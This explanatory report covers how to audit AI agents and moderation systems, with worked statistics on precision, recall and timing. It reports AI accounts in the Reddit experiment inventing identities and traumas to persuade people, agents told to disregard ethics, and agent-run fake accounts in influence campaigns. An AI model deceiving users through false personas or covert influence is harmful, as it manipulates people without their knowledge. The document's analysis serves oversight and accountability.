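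The admission was enough to prove that the accounts had broken the forum's rule. The moderators also found that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models without going back to the university's ethics commission, which had approved arguments based on the posters' values. The moderators could spot this because the researchers had filed a plan before they started. But the researchers had mentioned a provision that lets a group apply before it has fully defined each study, so the plan may not have been very precise, and it is difficult to depart from a plan that leaves the details open.

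The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordinating with communities before future experiments. A moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum is happy to give researchers data, especially if they ask first. So the researchers could probably have studied the forum openly, though not with hidden accounts.

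### Auditing the released comments

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts and found that 67.2% either adopted an identity or referred to someone else's. The paper's introduction puts the number of accounts at 34, so an auditor would want to know whether one is missing.

The 67.2% combines comments with "identity adoption", such as claiming to be a lawyer or an immigrant (42.9% of comments), and comments with "identity targeting" (46.1%). Some comments contained both. Jaidka and Ahmed define targeting as a reference to characteristics of the person addressed, but one of their examples merely mentions teenagers, and another mentions American tourists. The 42.9% is more useful for an audit of false personas, because the 67.2% also includes comments with targeting but no adoption.

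Even that number depends on which claims are counted. The study separately found claims to first-hand experience in 64.7% of comments, and a language model has no first-hand experience of school detention, just as it has no law degree. Llama 3.3, a language model, did all the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors, so the overall result is probably right. The archive is public, so anyone who prefers a stricter definition can use it to recount the comments.

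The archive does not link comments to models or conditions, so a recount cannot establish which model wrote a particular comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed could describe only the output of the whole group. The generic and personalised conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and the third condition used a specially trained GPT-4o. The researchers who ran the experiment must have recorded the conditions, since they reported separate results for each, but they did not release that record with the comments.

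Without a log, someone who received one of the replies can't tell whether a model first searched their history to guess their ethnicity and politics. If a reply contained an invented trauma, an auditor can't tell which company's model invented it or whether the prompt asked for it. Jaidka and Ahmed report that at least some of the agents had instructions to disregard ethical considerations, but they don't report which comments those instructions produced.

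Outsiders also have to take the researchers' word that a team member reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless. The claim is plausible, since 1,532 comments in four months is about 13 a day. The comments can't show whether the review took place, but if it did, the standard of review allowed a researcher to read and approve an invented first-person account of statutory rape. A log of the model version and human approval for each comment would have let outsiders check both.

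The list of accounts has the same weakness, because it came from the researchers. An auditor could search the forum for similar comments from other accounts, but only Reddit could look for accounts that shared a connection or a device. The totals also don't match, since the researchers' summary lists a total of 1,061 posts, while the archive covers 1,515 discussion threads and includes comments from five Reddit communities, not just r/ChangeMyView. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a pilot phase missing from the summary.

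The main result also rests on incomplete data. The researchers reported that 18% of personalised comments, 17% of generic ones and 9% of those in the forum's style earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. They excluded posts that later disappeared, leaving 478 of 1,061. If posters whom the AI failed to persuade were more likely to delete their posts, the true rates would be lower. An auditor would need the 583 excluded posts to check this.

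### Timing on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was meant only for AI agents, but people wanted to know how much of its content humans had prompted. Agents there appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and declare hostility to humanity, which attracted worldwide attention.

An agent's account was poor evidence of who wrote its posts, which might have come from the agent, its owner or a stranger. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents. Reporters also found that a security hole let anyone post as any agent.

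Li looked at the timing of posts instead. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at set intervals, which on Moltbook were at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post regularly, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean.

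An agent that posts at intervals of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours has a mean interval of 4 hours. Every interval is 1 hour from the mean, so the standard deviation is 1 hour and the coefficient of variation is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. An agent that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours also has a mean interval of 4 hours. The squared differences from the mean are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 144, which average 36, so the standard deviation is 6 hours and the coefficient is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

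Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, so the first agent would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a classification, so the method left more than 82% of the agents unclassified. Of the 9,838, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

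### Does irregular posting show human influence?

The second agent in the example could easily be autonomous. It might have posted every hour until its server failed overnight. Agents on Moltbook also decide at each check whether to post, which makes their posting irregular even without human involvement. If an agent posts with probability p at each check, independently of earlier checks, the coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks would have a coefficient of 0.71 and would not be classed as autonomous. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks to be classed that way.

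Regular posting doesn't prove autonomy either. A person could write twenty posts in an evening and schedule them to publish every four hours, which would give a coefficient of 0. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate regularity, though they would lose some flexibility. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may also be following a person's instructions, such as a prompt to found a religion. An auditor may be able to infer from timing when a person intervened, but not who wrote the agent's instructions.

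Some of the "autonomous" agents were probably not following Moltbook's four-hour cycle. They posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent on that cycle checks the site only six times a day. If it posted twice per check, the intervals between its posts would alternate between almost 0 and almost 4 hours, and their coefficient of variation would be about 1. A coefficient below 0.5 at that rate suggests a different schedule.

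Li had no sample of agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted, so the method needed support from other evidence. But timing was not significantly associated with promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts, or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts on X. The strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li suggests that the three signals measure different aspects of human influence, which is possible, but these results would also be expected if timing did not measure human influence at all.

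### The shutdown as a test

The main support for the method came from an outage of about 44 hours, when Moltbook went offline after the security problem came to light and its operators reset every agent's login credentials. Li argues that human-run agents should have returned first, since someone had to notice the restart and reconnect them. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

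The 36.9% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which puts the human-influenced share at 54.8%. It may refer to a different group of agents, but Li does not explain the discrepancy. Measured against 54.8%, the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33. That would still be large, so the discrepancy alone does not refute the argument.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown itself may have made agents look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 24 such intervals and one 44-hour gap for the shutdown, has a mean interval of 5.6 hours and a standard deviation of 7.8. Its coefficient of variation is therefore 1.4, and it would be classed as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing intervals under one second but does not mention removing the shutdown. If the gap stayed in, most agents that posted both before and after it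 would have looked irregular. Agents that posted only before or only after would have had no such gap, so the 87.7% could be partly an artefact.

The shares for shorter periods fit this explanation. After the restart, 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February. Both shares are far above the 15.3% for the full two weeks. The gap may not be the only cause, because shorter periods also leave less time for an agent's habits to change. Either way, a reader could reasonably take 15% or 40% from the same paper as the share of autonomous agents on Moltbook.

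Li's account of who returned first is inconsistent too. In one place, Li says that human-run agents returned first. In another, Li takes the high autonomous share after the restart as evidence that scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human-run ones. Either result might support the method, but both can't. And if every agent needed new credentials, the order of return mainly shows which owners were paying attention.

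Even the dates of the outage are uncertain. The times in the methods section, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, give an outage of almost 68 hours. According to the introduction, the forum went down on 1 February, which would fit an outage of 44 hours. But the paper also counts 101 comments by one group of accounts on 2 February, when the forum should have been offline under either set of dates. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Li has published the code, so someone could check these points.

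The paper's best-known conclusion, that humans were behind most of Moltbook's viral stories, rests on very weak evidence. Li traced each of six themes to the first author who used certain keywords. None of those authors was clearly autonomous, but the method could classify only four of the six. If four authors were picked at random from all those the method classified, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was autonomous.

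Li also treats a sharp fall in a theme after the restart as a sign of human seeding. But posts about "my human", a phrase Li attributes to the forum's own suggestions to agents, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than posts about consciousness. A theme can also fall because it goes out of fashion. Humans may well have written or prompted much of the famous material, especially since anyone could post as any agent, but the timing analysis adds little evidence that they did.

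### Coordinated accounts

Timing is stronger evidence that accounts are working together. Li found four Moltbook accounts that posted 131,399 comments, 32% of the total in the first part of the study, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to show this pattern across 877 posts.

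That does not establish who ran the accounts. Li attributes all four to one person, but their comments varied more than those of typical accounts, and Li concedes that this is evidence against a single operator. Several people could have shared a script.

The approach has worked on Twitter. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes a 2023 study of more than a thousand fake accounts that used ChatGPT. The researchers could detect the accounts by their coordination, but software for recognising AI-written text could not distinguish them from humans. Looking for coordination helps only with groups, so it would not reveal a single agent that hides critical posts on a council forum.

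A forum could also test accounts directly, with a puzzle that a language model solves in a second and a person can't solve quickly. This would only briefly stop someone who types posts by hand, because they could give the puzzle to a chatbot and paste in its answer. A correct solution shows that the account had access to a model at that moment, but not that the model chose or wrote the post.

### Records held by model providers

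Operators who use a commercial language model leave another trail, because the provider receives their prompts. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two groups. One appeared to be based in Russia and ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. The other, apparently in Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. It also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these attracted little attention.

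The prompts contained information that readers could not have found in the published material. The Russian group used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these reports revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The research centre's local staff apparently did honest work and did not know who employed them. An auditor who interviewed them or tested their articles for AI-generated text would probably have found nothing wrong.

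A provider can also see what an agent or its operator tried and failed to do, including refused requests, which leave no trace on a forum. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who posed as Chinese immigrants, workers and students in the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, but its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

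But the provider sees only work done through its service. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the Russian group use its models to create campaign content. The company had said something similar in August about another Russian-linked campaign built around a dubious think tank. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* explains that ChatGPT produced promotional material for the think tank, while its website text came from elsewhere.

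The records can also be authentic and still contain lies. The Russian group's reports took credit for events that it had nothing to do with, presumably to impress the superior, and OpenAI warned that its claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". An auditor has to look for confirmation outside the records, and how much of it exists varies from claim to claim:

| Claim in OpenAI's October report | Main evidence | Who could check it |
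|---|---|---|
| The Russian group wrote mostly in Russian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location | Prompts and connection records | OpenAI and anyone to whom it gives the records |
| The group said it had sent schools in Lima a fake official email about events on Ukraine | Its internal report, and matching stories in the press | Journalists who ask the schools for the email |
| Seven invented journalists published nearly 100 articles | The articles | Anyone who knows the names |
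| The Iranian group's comments attracted little attention | Public counts of views, likes and replies | Anyone who knows the accounts |

Outsiders have checked some of these reports. OpenAI did not name the publications that ran the Iranian group's articles, but Bot Mutiny says that NPR identified two of them, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, and asked both for comment. In the August case, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that researchers whom the think tank listed as affiliates said they were not affiliated with it. This confirms that the think tank was deceptive, but readers still depend mostly on OpenAI to know who was behind it.

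OpenAI sometimes has a stake in what it reports. In June 2026, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. It also covered false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if the public associates criticism of them with foreign propaganda. The report may still be accurate, and OpenAI presumably knows more about these accounts than anyone else. But it chose which campaigns to investigate and which prompts to quote. An independent auditor would want to see the prompts in full, along with similar accounts that OpenAI examined and decided not to ban.

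### Agents that run on downloaded models

An operator can avoid leaving records with a provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, an account of a *New York Times* investigation from September 2026, reports that state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used agents built on Chinese open models to run thousands of fake accounts. The agents opened accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok and filled them with false political information. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

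If the operators ran these models on their own machines, the models' developers would have no prompts to examine. The platforms would still have records of when the accounts opened, how they connected and what they posted. Those records can help link accounts to each other and perhaps to an operator, but they don't contain the agents' instructions.

The instructions matter because one of the firms disputes what its agents were for. IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. The investigation describes this as an attempt to manipulate political debate. The company's co-founder says it was defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and says the agents were not very good at attracting engagement.

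Posts on both sides of an argument could come from a test, a campaign to inflame the argument, or work for several clients. The Zurich researchers had at least registered their study and applied for ethics approval before they began, so others could compare their later explanation with those documents. IntelEye could support its explanation with a dated research plan and the agents' original prompts, if somebody outside the company had received a copy or a hash of them before the agents started posting.

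## Checking conduct against the rules

An auditor with a complete and genuine log still has to decide whether the agent's actions followed its rules. A moderating agent can err by hiding posts that broke no rule or by leaving up posts that broke one.

### Precision and recall

Suppose residents write 500 posts on the planning forum in one week. The auditor reads them all and compares each verdict with what the agent did:

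| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hid it | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Agent left it up | 8 | 476 | 484 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

Precision is the share of hidden posts that broke a rule, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the agent hid, here 12 of 20, or 60%. A high score on just one of these is easy to get. An agent that hid only the most obvious insult would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 5%, and one that hid every post would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 4%.

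Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is much higher, at 488 of 500, or 97.6%, but an agent that never hid anything would score 96% because most posts break no rule. An operator who reports only accuracy therefore tells readers very little about how well the agent enforces the rules.

Nobody can read every post on a large platform, so the auditor needs two samples. The auditor uses a sample of hidden posts to estimate precision, the share of hidden posts that broke the rules. Finding rule-breaking posts that the agent missed requires a sample of all posts, because the agent never hid them.

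### The audit of Bluesky

Bluesky, which has nearly 40 million users, publishes its moderation decisions as it makes them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used this record for the first large audit of the network's default moderation. The system works like this:

1. Users' posts sit on servers that anyone can query. A relay combines new posts from all the servers into one public stream, called the firehose.
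2. A labeler, which is an account that moderates, takes in the firehose and attaches labels such as "porn", "rude" or "threat" to some posts. It can also act on users' reports.
3. The labeler publishes its labels in a second public stream, with the address of each post and the time of the label.
4. The user's app hides the post, shows a warning or merely displays the label, depending on the label and the user's settings.

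Anyone can run a labeler, but Bluesky's own applies to every new user by default. It issued 18.3 million labels in 2025, 15.7 million of them on posts. The stream contains the posts' addresses but not their text, so Singh and colleagues had to fetch the posts separately. They could match only about 10.7 million labels to a post, because some posts no longer existed and some servers were unavailable. Losing a third of the post labels is a limitation, especially if the worst posts were the most likely to disappear.

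Bluesky also runs labelers for five countries to comply with local law. These are less open, because Bluesky does not list their labels in advance and users cannot change the settings. Three of the five had issued a total of 115 labels.

The stream does not record whether a person or a program made each decision. Singh and colleagues inferred this from the delay between a post and its label. The median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" but only seconds for "porn" (7.1 in the paper's introduction, 5.5 in its detailed results). No team of people could label millions of images that quickly, so the short delays are convincing evidence of automation.

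The long delays are weaker evidence of human review, since a program could also act immediately on a report that arrived a week after the post. Half of the takedown labels came between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, and the 210,516 posts taken down included only 31,129 distinct ones. A few bulk removals of duplicates would also fit these figures.

Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people applied "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". However, it says people applied none of the "sexual-figurative" labels, which are for sexual art and had a median delay of 10.8 days. An earlier Bluesky report explains that this label mostly went to artists who had appealed after software misclassified their work. A field in the stream recording human approval would have made this inference unnecessary.

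To measure precision and recall, two of the co-authors judged whether 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random posts from the firehose were safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 1,827 of the 2,000 posts, which is high even allowing for chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found 83.7% of the labelled posts unsafe, a precision of 0.837. They also found 27 of the random posts unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 0.222.

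The precision figure needs some care, because Singh and colleagues sampled each of nine labels about equally, although "porn" is far more common than the rest:

| Label | Number in the data | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| porn | 7,360,828 | 1.000 |
| sexual | 2,243,593 | 0.856 |
| rude | 219,712 | 0.509 |
| intolerant | 38,021 | 0.667 |
| threat | 11,640 | 0.892 |

Weighting all nine labels by how often Bluesky used them gives a precision of about 0.95, so a typical Bluesky label is more reliable than the headline figure suggests. However, the annotators rejected almost half of the "rude" labels. This may overstate Bluesky's errors, because 97% of the "rude" posts in the sample were replies and the annotators did not see the posts being replied to.

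The check was also lenient because it measured only whether a labelled post was unsafe, so a "threat" label on a merely rude post counted as correct. Elsewhere in the data, Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had labelled an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as "self-harm", although people were sharing it as political commentary.

The recall figure is much less certain because it rests on 27 posts. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 41%. Narrowing that to five percentage points either way would take a random sample of roughly 10,000 posts. The result also depends on how strict the annotators were. If they had found 12 of the 21 unlabelled posts acceptable, recall would have been 6 of 15, or 40%. Co-authors know the policies well, but they also know what the study is trying to measure. Outside annotators who don't know which posts have labels would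 be better.

Ten of the 27 posts were of the kinds that Bluesky's software handles, and it caught six of them. Human moderators caught none of the other 17, which were of the kinds they handle. This is not surprising, since moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported.

Because Bluesky has published some of its moderation code, the auditors could also investigate why the software missed harmful posts. A commercial image classifier, Hive, scores each image in many categories, and Bluesky's program Automod applies a label if certain scores pass a threshold, which is 0.96 for self-harm. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled images and found the most similar unlabelled image for each. They judged 36 of these unlabelled images to be harmful posts that both Bluesky and their own copy of Automod had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score was fairly high but below the threshold. In the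 other 14, the high scores were in categories that Automod ignores. Few audits trace errors to a specific fault that an operator could fix, as this one did, though the code dates from 2024 and Bluesky may have changed the rules since.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

An outsider can trace a decision in Bluesky's stream to the post itself, but can't do this in the EU's DSA Transparency Database. Platforms write the database's entries themselves, and each entry gives the type of content, the grounds and the dates, but no text or link to the post. Nobody can calculate precision or recall from these entries, but researchers can check whether a platform's entries agree with its own transparency reports.

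Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days, from September 2023. They found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. In one of the clearest, summarised in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database.

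The European Commission has since introduced standard templates for the reports, starting with the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports with 630 million database entries for the same six months. The two sources should give the same number of actions that a platform took on its own initiative against breaches of its terms. For several platforms they are nowhere near:

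| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X submits entries only about illegal content, and they are hard to believe. It classified almost all of its roughly 218,000 entries as synthetic media, and claimed to have made practically every decision without automation and on the same day the content appeared. X's report was much better than its entries, so Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams produce the two. Facebook and Instagram still entered no fully automated decisions.

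The new reports must also state how accurate automated moderation is. Software can have high accuracy but low recall, which is the share of rule-breaking items it catches. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 for user content but a recall of 0.0015. Taken literally, its software caught 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for ads, so it may have calculated the two recall figures differently. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52.

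Outsiders can't check any of these figures without the underlying posts. Tessa and colleagues propose that regulators and approved researchers obtain platform data, reconstruct the entries that should exist and compare them with the actual ones. This would test whether the entries are true, whereas comparing a platform's entries with its report tests only whether the two agree. The Digital Services Act separately requires yearly audits.

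### Testing with the same items over time

Moderation records contain only decisions about real posts. If an agent hides twice as many posts in June as in May, it may have become stricter, or people may have become ruder. If the agent is sent the same test items each month, any change in its decisions on them can't be due to changes in what people post.

AI Watchman, the system that Dai and colleagues built to monitor refusals, applies this idea to language models. It asks each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, always using the same version of each page, and records which ones the model refuses. It also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for Israel-related pages rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise, so the change was specific to GPT-4.1.

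In early September, GPT-5 also began to refuse two pages about abortion, and GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose soon afterwards. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. A single query would miss that refusal a quarter of the time. An auditor should therefore repeat any test that seems to show a change, and also some tests that seem to show none.

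AI Watchman can't show why a model changed. OpenAI announced no new policy on abortion. Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but the timing may be a coincidence. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is also different from hiding a post on a forum.

An auditor of the planning forum could still use the method. Testing the agent on fifty invented posts, including pairs that differ only in which company they criticise, would show how it treats cases that have not come up yet. Repeating the test weekly would reveal an unannounced change, but the auditor would need the log to find out what happened to post 212, about Calder Homes. Posting invented insults on the live forum would expose residents to them. The auditor could test a private copy of the agent instead, but would need evidence that the copy has the same prompt and model as the live agent.

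### When moderators disagree

All of these measures depend on someone knowing the right answer. If experienced moderators disagree about what counts as an insult, an auditor's verdict may be no more authoritative than any of theirs.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) measured how often Reddit moderators disagree. They studied 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years in 24 communities that publish their moderation logs. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions on the same content. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions.

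Most of these disputes were not between people. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93% of those the bot removed a comment and a person then restored it. One bot removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here" because its racism filter included the word "europoor". That is a faulty filter, not a disagreement about values. Only 7.8% of disputes began and ended with a human moderator, which is about 1% of everything in the logs. (The paper also says that 54% of disputes involved only humans. The two figures are compatible only if the 54% counts individual actions by people.)

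The true level of disagreement between people is probably higher than 1%. The 4.3 million actions covered 3.7 million comments, so most comments received only one decision, and nobody tested whether a second moderator would have agreed. The communities were mostly political or controversial, and the data end in November 2022, before language models were widely used for moderation.

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed, and compared the models' decisions with the moderators' final ones. They scored each model by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two possible decisions and averages the two scores. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 on disputes that involved a bot, but only 0.51 on disputes between people.

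Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash. But the task was hard because the models saw only the comment and the community's description and rules, without the surrounding conversation. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs because moderators had acted on a whole thread, and in those cases the comment alone may not show why they acted. For now, an auditor should not treat a language model's verdict as the right answer in a dispute.

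### Separating procedure from judgement

The objection is much weaker against checks of procedure, such as whether the agent cited a rule from its declaration, whether that version was in force at 13:26, and whether an officer approved the ban before the agent carried it out. Two auditors with the same reliable log should give the same answers, and a failure is a breach regardless of what anyone thinks of the post.

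When a check depends on judgement, the auditor should report a range. Suppose a panel of five residents reviews 100 posts that the agent hid. They all agree that 80 broke the rules and that 4 did not, and they split on the other 16. The auditor can then report that the agent's precision, the share of hidden posts that broke the rules, is between 80% and 96%, depending on how the split cases are counted, and publish those cases. If the range is too wide to be useful, the council should probably clarify the rule.

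Borderline cases can also reveal bias, even if no one decides whether each post broke the rules. Suppose the panel is split on 20 posts that criticise Calder Homes and 20 that praise it, and the agent hid 18 of the critical posts and 3 of the favourable ones. Each decision might be defensible, but the difference would still need an explanation.

Post 212 passes the procedural check because its log entry cites a version of a declared rule that applied at the time. The panel might well disagree on whether a sponsoring company counts as "another participant". The auditor should report both the procedural result and the panel's finding.

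### AI note writers on X

An agent that writes posts is harder to score, because a post can mislead without breaking any declared rule. The largest body of evidence on such agents comes from Community Notes, where X users write notes that correct or add context to other people's posts, and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it "Helpful". AI agents have been able to propose notes since September 2025.

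In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X, describe the rules for AI agents that write notes. Some are procedural checks that software can carry out. Before an agent may publish, at least 95% of its last 50 notes must contain working links and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. Another program predicts whether raters will find the notes helpful.

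Human ratings then determine how many notes the agent may publish each day. X calculates the agent's score by subtracting the number of its notes rated "Not Helpful" from the number rated "Helpful" and dividing by its total number of notes. An agent with 15 helpful and 5 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a score of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. A score of 20% raises the limit to 500.

Whether AI writers do better than people depends on the comparison. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the think tank R Street, found that raters judged 18.0% of AI notes helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the human rate. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker tested their own AI writer and found that raters judged 13.1% of its notes helpful, compared with 18.0% of human notes. But raters also judged fewer of its notes unhelpful, 1.1% compared with 4.1%.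 Li and Bakker warn that AI writers submit notes later, so their notes collect fewer ratings, and that X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, checks the ratings of its notes every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if it seems unlikely to do well. A deleted note never gets the status "Not Helpful", so an auditor who looked only at surviving notes would overestimate the writer's performance. Miller and colleagues count deletions as low-quality outcomes. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that about 9% of the Community Writer's notes earn the "Helpful" status when deleted notes are included.

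A "Helpful" rating is not the same as accuracy. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and both people and AI agents proposed notes, but none received enough agreement to appear. The notes that do appear may be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. If most notes that appear are accurate, the system would have high precision but low recall for accurate notes.

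The rating is an even weaker test of the Community Writer, because X trained one of its models on what raters had previously found helpful. Its ratings therefore partly measure how well it has learned raters' preferences. To assess accuracy, an auditor would have to check the sources of a random sample of notes, including those that X never showed.

X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders could count the notes the AI writers produced, but they could not tell who operated the writers. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight anonymous bots had written 50.3% of the visible notes so far that month. Outsiders learned that X itself ran most of the dominant accounts only in the autumn, when X's engineers published their paper and code. DiResta found that six accounts using the Community Writer had written 55% of all "Helpful" notes in September.

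Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer follows the same quotas as its competitors and runs separately from X's internal systems. The public data can help outsiders check the quotas, but not the separation. DiResta also points out that X doesn't have to pay for its own Grok models or for access to posts, while outside operators do. X could have named itself as the operator on each account's profile from the first day without revealing how the software worked.

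## Who audits, who pays and who grants access

Suppose an audit finds that the council's agent was right to hide post 212, the one about Calder Homes. Its writer will want to know who picked the auditor. Independence has at least five parts, and an auditor can have some of them without the others:

| Part | What it depends on | How it could fail in the planning forum |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who chooses the auditor and can replace it | The council drops an auditor who criticised the agent |
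| Payment | Who pays, and whether the fee depends on the result | Calder Homes pays |
| Standard | Who decides what counts as a breach | The council tells the auditor that "participant" includes sponsors |
| Access | Who decides which evidence the auditor sees | The council hands over the log but not the prompt |
| Publication | Who decides what the public can read | The council publishes only the favourable half |

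A retired judge who audits without pay would be safe from financial pressure, but could still reach the wrong conclusion if the council chose which log entries the judge saw.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

The best evidence on how these roles work comes from Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services covered in August 2026.

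These audits examine platforms rather than individual agents. For example, an auditor of Reddit would check whether the company handles complaints about removals properly, but not whether Rules Hub was right to remove a particular post.

The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards: the fee can't depend on the result, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm that wants next year's contract still has a reason not to upset its client. Few firms compete for the work. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert's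 analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam.

For each legal obligation, the auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion on the platform negative. The most widely quoted totals come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
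|---|---|---|
| Obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement. It sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

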